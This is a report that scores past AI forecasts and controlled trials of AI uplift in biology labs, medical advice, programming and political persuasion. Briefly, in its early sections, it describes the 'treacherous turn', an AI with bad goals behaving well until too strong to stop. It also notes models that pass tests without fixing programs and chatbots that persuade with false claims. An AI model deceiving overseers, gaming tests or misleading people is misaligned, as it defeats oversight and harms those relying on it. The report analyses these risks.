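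But Barnett is right that MIRI also treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and the 2017 talk separated learning the right objective from getting a system to pursue it. Language models have made learning the objective look easier. That is a reason to think alignment is less difficult, but a limited one if getting a system to pursue the objective was always most of the difficulty.

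Some early writers also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, AI would understand instructions only when it was nearly too late for developers to use that skill for safety. MIRI's Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early. Developers have now had several years to train models with the help of models that understand plain English.

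Defenders of the older view also argue that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but may not correct wrong values, which need not make its predictions any worse. Critics answer that training can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions, which is true of behaviour the trainers can see. The two sides disagree about situations that training never covered, and about systems that behave well only because it serves some other goal.

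To test Barnett's reading, a developer could have a language model score possible outcomes while a second, powerful system searches for the highest score. If people also approve of the outcomes the search finds, specification is largely solved. If people find them horrible, the problem in the burning building example remains. Ordinary conversations don't test this, because nobody in them is searching for extreme cases.

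Testing Yudkowsky's reading requires evidence about systems that know what people want, would gain by doing something else and have no reason to think anyone is watching. His reading would be less likely if such systems kept behaving well as they became more capable, and more likely if a system gave the right answer to a moral question and then acted against it. Everyday helpfulness is weak evidence either way, because Bostrom expected an AI with bad goals to cooperate until it was strong enough not to, which he called the treacherous turn. That expectation makes the theory very hard to refute in advance, which is a serious weakness in a forecast, though the theory could still be true.

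### Refuted, bypassed or untested

Some of these claims failed, and others stopped mattering because AI arrived by another route. Several have not yet faced a test.

| Claim | Source | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement to one AI system will rarely help another | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Refuted |
| A hand-built database of facts is a promising route to AI | Hanson, 2008 | Refuted |
| Understanding English is nearly as hard as controlling the world | Comment praised by Yudkowsky, 2010 | Looks wrong, by years so far |
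| A human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bypassed |
| A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define it in code | Bostrom, 2014 | Bypassed |
| People could question a confined AI through a narrow channel | Bostrom, 2014 | Mostly bypassed |
| One project could pull far ahead within weeks | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Untested |
| An AI with bad goals could behave well until it is too strong to stop | Bostrom, 2014 | Untested at that level of power |

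Early predictions that don't match how current AI was built could become relevant again if developers change their methods. Developers didn't have to define happiness in code to build a chatbot, but they also train models with automatic scores, such as whether a program passes its tests. Models have sometimes learned to pass the tests without fixing the program, which is a minor case of the failure early writers described, where a system meets its stated goal but not the intended one. Cheaper training could also make it more plausible that a small project will build advanced AI, since a group that can't afford to do so today might be able to in a few years.

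## Recent AI forecasts scored: test results against real-world effects

Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its effects can be compared fairly only if the same people make both, about the same technology and over the same period. The website AI Digest collected such forecasts for 2025. It asked 421 people to predict how AI systems would score on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They also predicted AI companies' revenue, public concern about technology, and the risk ratings OpenAI would give its own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers after the year ended.

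### One year, 421 forecasters

The last column of this table divides the change the median forecaster expected by the change that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and a lower figure means forecasters underestimated the change.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
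| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 660% |

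Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, but the Cybench forecast was nearly as poor as the revenue forecast. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen forecasters and found two likely reasons for the Cybench error. Some forecasters had not extended the trend in earlier scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test attracts scrutiny. This second group's mistake about company behavior made a capability forecast less accurate.

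Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. This conclusion is fair, but there were only two direct questions about effects, and the starting data for both were poor.

AI Digest gave forecasters a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By the end of 2024, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion. If most forecasters multiplied the starting figure by the growth they expected, as many of their explanations suggest, the outdated number accounts for a bit under half of the forecast's shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

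The forecast for public concern was too high, but the error is hard to interpret. The starting figure was about 0.4 percent, and Epoch AI suspects that many people who expected a small rise chose a round number such as 1 or 2 percent. The actual rise equals about two more people in a poll of 1,000. The few who forecast more than 5 percent were more clearly wrong, because some of them expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make AI a national issue within the year.

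The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings depended on both what its models could do and how the company decided to rate them. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three rose. Epoch AI attributes the low figure for weapons mainly to doubts that a model could help people with only basic training, which biology experts also underestimated. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

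Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast for reasons that have little to do with ability. Forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, and each benchmark has a maximum score, so a forecast is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. Some people still predicted a RE-Bench score above the estimated maximum of 1.82. Developers also train their models to do well on prominent tests, which makes a rise in scores more predictable.

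The results in the table need some qualification. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, around the time of the survey, and AI Digest updated the starting scores several weeks after people began answering. If improvement is measured from o3's score of 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, forecasters expected 1.8 times the actual improvement. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

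AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not representative of the public. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The forecasters put AI revenue at about half the real figure, although people with these views might be expected to overestimate it.

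### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

A one-year forecast leaves little time for its predicted mechanism to go wrong. A longer forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop each year up to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) interviewed him about how the forecast had turned out for the article *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

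The essay's capability forecasts were very accurate. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, which would then learn to write "notes to self" while working towards an answer, now called chain of thought. Next he expected "bureaucracies", in which several models call on each other and check each other's work, and AI assistants in 2026. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave, though he says he was lucky to get the exact years. He made the forecasts by asking what the obvious next step would be for somebody who already had the current technology.

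Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would turn chatbots into agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In the 2010s, researchers had trained programs to play games at a superhuman level, and he expected companies to train language models on games too, such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Companies instead trained their models on problems in programming, mathematics and web research. The difference probably matters for risk, because a model that learned by winning at Diplomacy would have had far more practice at deceiving people than one that learned by fixing software.

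Kokotajlo also imagined assistants that would play video games with their owners. He now thinks he should have estimated the costs and revenue more carefully, because processing live video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money. Forecasters made a similar mistake about videotex, which could do what they described but gave customers little reason to pay for it.

Kokotajlo's record on adoption is mixed. His forecast of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 was too low, and he agrees that he overestimated how fast manufacturers would build new chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said this did not describe his essay in general. His objection has some merit, because he also underestimated physical progress when he predicted that there would be no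 self-driving cars.

The story was most wrong about society's response. In it, political groups used AI to produce huge amounts of propaganda and to censor what their followers saw, and by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives were using completely separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo says the propaganda did appear, but not on the scale he feared, and he counts the prediction of separate technologies as a failure. Some users left for Bluesky after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of people on the left stayed.

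Kokotajlo used to attribute this to governments, parties and companies being slower to use AI for such purposes than he expected, but he is no longer sure that they were. He also suggests that he extended a trend that then stopped. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in favour of the left, and he expected them to use AI to do it more effectively until conservatives left and built their own systems. Instead, this kind of moderation became unfashionable among companies, and some switched sides.

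Collier's technical explanation was that developers have found it hard to give a model partisan views because models trained on similar text reach similar opinions. Kokotajlo thought this plausible but replied that a competent manipulator would tilt the model too slightly for outsiders to detect. But the developer would need to measure whether users were changing their minds, and Kokotajlo doubts that companies are doing this.

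He remains unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda has been. He says it could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anybody realising, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That is a reasonable argument about the propaganda itself, but a much weaker defence of the rest of the story, because people would notice if the internet had divided into separate technologies.

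Kokotajlo called the essay's predictions about chip factories too imprecise to judge properly, and the same is true of much of the rest. Judging forecasts by this essay also introduces selection bias, since people still discuss it in 2026 largely because it did so well, and most other AI stories written in 2021 have not been reviewed in this way.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027. It contains many more numbers than the 2021 essay. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with events up to early 2026 and puts the overall pace at about 65 percent of what the scenario predicted. At a pace of 50 percent, the world would take six months to get as far as the scenario did in three. A simple formula converts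 a pace into a new date:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

The date 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace from then on, an event the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen in December 2027.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging over categories gives between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging over the 15 separate predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of those are about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected.

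One capability forecast was too high. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. Its revenue forecast was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year for the leading company against about $20 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. The scenario also forecast that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among the top American companies was at most two months.

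The prediction furthest behind was how much AI would speed up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog that discussed the grading, reported that the pace on this measure was only 17 percent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the speed-up had grown at about the rate they expected, not at 17 percent of it, but from a lower starting point. They had estimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 before the first careful trial came out, and the AI Futures Project now considers that estimate too high.

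In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may come from their removal of some old predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. By then, two predictions about society's response had failed. The AI Futures Project called its prediction about public attention to AI "our biggest predictive error" because the poll it had chosen showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

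The authors wondered whether they had picked a bad measure of public attention, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader trusted the poll over the authors' impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. Another suggestion was to leave public attention out of the pace, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That makes sense for predicting dates, but it would make the overall grade closer to a capability score, and readers could no longer use it to judge how well the authors had foreseen the public's reaction.

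The grade for research speed then reversed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

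A prediction that looked like the scenario's worst in February looked too cautious nine months later. Much of the change was probably real, but nobody can directly measure the effect, which comes from AI companies using their own models internally. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were actually anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters' own expectations moved about as much. They pushed their dates back during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027.

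### When the capability forecast itself was too low

The AI Digest results might suggest that people can forecast ability and stumble only over its effects. A larger exercise from 2022 contradicts this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, who have unusually good records on general questions. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 had resolved when the organisers published Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* analysis. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

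| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these outcomes less than a 10 percent chance, and the experts gave them about 25 percent. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and were looking roughly three years ahead. AI Digest's forecasters looked one year ahead and already believed in rapid progress, and either difference could explain why they did so much better.

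The tournament's forecasters also erred in the other direction, overestimating progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Such machines already existed in 2022, so the forecasters mostly misjudged how many more of them somebody would pay for.

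No group of individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of extinction. So far, then, being right about benchmarks doesn't help us decide whose risk estimates to trust.

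The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its capability forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

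That jump looks bigger than it was because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still clearly wrong, because the panel had expected the improvement to take five years.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, made a forecast for the whole year on a similar question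 in mid-January. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that forecast already looked too conservative by early March.

These medians don't show how much the experts disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

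The panel's forecasts about adoption and its consequences will take longer to check. Experts expect the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 in 2030. The median expert also expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. The earliest hiring forecast comes due at the end of 2026. Even if it proves right, that would not establish that AI was the cause, because some panellists attributed the low hiring to the wider economy.

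### Sales and reactions

Real-world effects have been somewhat harder to forecast one year ahead than test scores. There is no good evidence that they are harder to forecast three or more years ahead, because the tournament's capability forecasts were so poor over that range. Kokotajlo's essay suggests that they are, since it was strong on ability but failed on propaganda and politics, but it is the work of one unusually good forecaster.

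Capability forecasts have mostly been too low, with some exceptions from people who expected very fast progress, such as the *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. Forecasts of how the public and governments would react have mostly been too high. Forecasters expected more public concern than polls found. They also expected the internet to split along political lines and the Chinese government to take over AI development, but neither had happened when the forecasts were reviewed. British planners in the 1930s made a similar mistake when they predicted mass panic. At least one government reaction came sooner than forecast. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict China's access to chips in 2024, and it did so in 2022.

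Revenue errors have gone both ways. AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, and *AI 2027* underestimated it slightly. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a revenue rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. A March 2026 review, *How did Leo do*, found that the best figure so far was $60 billion and called this the essay's clearest miss. One reader thought that being within a factor of two with several months left was not bad. Aschenbrenner also expected freely available models to fall far behind, but according to a scorecard described in the same discussion, they were about three to six months behind the best models. This error about access is a serious one for any risk model in which only a few companies control the most capable systems.

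People also disagree about whether AI revenue is high or low for what the models can do. Epoch AI quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", meaning slowly, but it thought the revenue figures might count against this. Second Thoughts takes a middle position. It considers revenue enormous for such a young technology but still far below what the benchmark scores would imply, probably because companies find AI difficult to fit into their work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel has since become less cautious and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

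None of these positions can be scored without a stated link between ability and revenue. Lifland and colleagues propose one in their August update, using a combined measure of many benchmarks called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue at the leading company has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = starting revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold every year. The forecasters expect less, between fivefold and sevenfold, and warn that the formula ignores profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for its customers. The forecast may well be wrong. But if the index rises as expected and revenue does not, the result will show that the forecasters were right about capability and wrong about adoption. Most of the older forecasts were too vague to be checked this way.

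## Controlled trials: does a capable model make its users more capable?

Benchmarks measure what a model does alone, but in most threat models a person has to do something with the model's answers. An uplift trial measures that step. Researchers randomly assign some people to do a task with AI and others to do it with whatever else they would normally use, such as a search engine. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the AI, so the difference between their results is the uplift:

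uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The model's score does not appear in this formula. A model could answer every question correctly and still give no uplift if its users misunderstood it or could have found the answers elsewhere. Trial organisers give participants access to the model and pay them to attempt the task, so a trial doesn't show how many people would want to do the task or whether anybody would stop them.

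Researchers have run experiments of this kind in several fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave people descriptions of an illness. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) timed programmers for METR, and METR (2026) reported a follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots argue about politics with British adults. The brackets in the table show confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

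| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of AI | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Internet without AI | Finishing three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Mid-2025 |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 British adults | Any usual source, mostly the web | Naming a relevant condition | Odds 1.76 times higher without AI (1.45 to 2.13) | 2024 |
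| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | Their other tasks, without AI | Time per task | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | Early 2025 |
| METR, returning programmers | 10 | Their other tasks, without AI | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | Late 2025 |
| METR, new programmers | 47 | Their other tasks, without AI | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | Late 2025 |
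| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 British adults | No persuasive conversation | Agreement with a political statement, out of 100 | 9.4 points on average | Up to early 2025 |

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The participants in the biology trial were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four people with AI and five without it finished all three core tasks.

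With numbers this small, a trial can miss a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17.5 percent, an increase that would matter to anyone worried about biological weapons. The trial does make a very large uplift unlikely, because the upper end of the interval is 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

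Several secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterward because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

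Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A common explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through hands-on practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do today, because developers can fix bad advice much more easily than a lack of hands-on skill.

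Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, or a laboratory trial of similar size with trained biologists. Trained people could recognise bad advice and would have less to learn, so they might gain more from AI than novices do. But Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because they supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

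### From a test score to a risk multiplier

Experts estimated how much AI would raise the risk before any laboratory trial this large had produced results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments.

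Most participants did not expect AI to do that well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. These experts expected the capability at least five years too late, much as forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's performance on the benchmarks.

The fivefold increase is a forecast about the mechanism, and the same experts' other answers cast doubt on it. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a good score on a written test, although making a live virus is a far more direct step toward an epidemic. The experts may have treated the test score as a sign of other dangers, such as help for trained virologists. It is at least as likely that they vaguely expected risk to rise several times if AI became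 very good at biology, and gave similar numbers whatever the question.

A second survey gives another reason for doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, while the laboratory trial was under way or awaiting results. If the earlier multiplier had been right, the forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 should have been about 1.5 percent, but it was again 0.3 percent. This does not prove that anybody abandoned the multiplier, because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak.

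The 77 forecasters also predicted the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. The superforecasters said 8 and 16 percent. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate was 0.7 percent, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

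Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows which inputs a multiplier of this kind needs. Righetti starts with the number of people with some relevant education, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, and what share would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. In the main scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers with planning.

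| | Without the new AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The assumptions about who would try are probably the weakest part of the model. It starts from about 0.3 attempts per million capable biologists a year, and there are very few past cases to support these assumptions. The uncertainty is so large that the bottom of the second range equals the central estimate in the first column. Still, a reader can see each assumption and change it, which officials in the 1930s could not do with the Air Staff's estimate of fifty casualties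 per ton.

Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, defines the scenario by a result that a trial could produce. In Hong and colleagues' data, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. A standard calculation from their counts gives a range of about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. So mid-2025 models probably did not give novices the 10-point increase, even on tasks easier than making influenza.

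The 2025 experts also thought that defences could cancel most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent when companies secured their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

### Members of the public with medical questions

The medical trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the models alone as well as the people who used them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The three models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when Bean and colleagues gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time,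 and did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, often because the user had left something out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. About a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and users left the correct one out of their final answer roughly half the time. In one case, two users described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

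A cheaper test without human participants would have missed much of this. When a second model played the patient, the two models identified a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants earned £2.25 for assessing a hypothetical illness, and someone who is really ill would presumably take more care. But expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier study cited by Bean and colleagues, doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

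### Programmers on their own projects

In the software trial, Becker and colleagues avoided the problem of inexperienced users by recruiting 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

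The interval begins at 2 percent, so the slowdown may have been slight. The programmers also already knew the code well, and the projects were large and mature, with strict standards. AI probably helps more with unfamiliar work. The finding about beliefs matters more widely because many claims about AI's benefits come from asking users how much time they saved.

By late 2025 both groups in METR's follow-up seemed to be working faster with AI, although neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was larger because the trial missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial also lost programmers who refused to give up AI for half of their work, and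 a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

Wide adoption of AI had made the comparison unreliable. The same will happen in other fields, because a trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they become less typical as others come to depend on it. Some programmers were also running several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

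Company records avoid the refusal problem but have no randomly chosen control group. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that the firm Faros AI collected on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers were still getting more done in May 2026, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A trial that times one person's work can miss extra work and problems for the rest of the team.

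### Chatbots and political opinions

In the persuasion experiments, the AI acted on people directly, so nobody had to use its advice well. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it, for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

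People who worried about AI propaganda often expected it to work by tailoring messages to each person. Tailoring added only 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). Instructing the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The capability forecast was therefore right, but the expected method was largely wrong. This matters for defence because restricting access to personal data would do little against a chatbot that persuades by making many claims. Many of those claims are also false. Under this instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent.

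Limiting access to the largest models would not prevent much persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) more persuasive. A small, freely available model gained about 3 points when a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI could be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

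However, the participants had signed up for paid surveys, whereas an election campaign would first have to get voters to start a long political conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. If 40 percent of the average 9.4-point effect lasts a month, each person who has the conversation moves by about 3.8 points. If one voter in a hundred has it (an invented figure), the average voter moves by less than 0.04 points. Opponents could also use chatbots, and agreeing more with one policy doesn't necessarily change how someone votes.

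### Whether agents make the trials obsolete

The main objection to this evidence is that it is out of date and tests the wrong way of using models. The medical results appeared 16 months after data collection ended, and even the newest models in the table are about a year old. More importantly, most of these trials studied people asking a model for help. An agent can do much of the work itself, so its user has fewer chances to leave out information, misread an answer or choose the wrong suggestion. The model's score when tested alone would then better predict the outcome.

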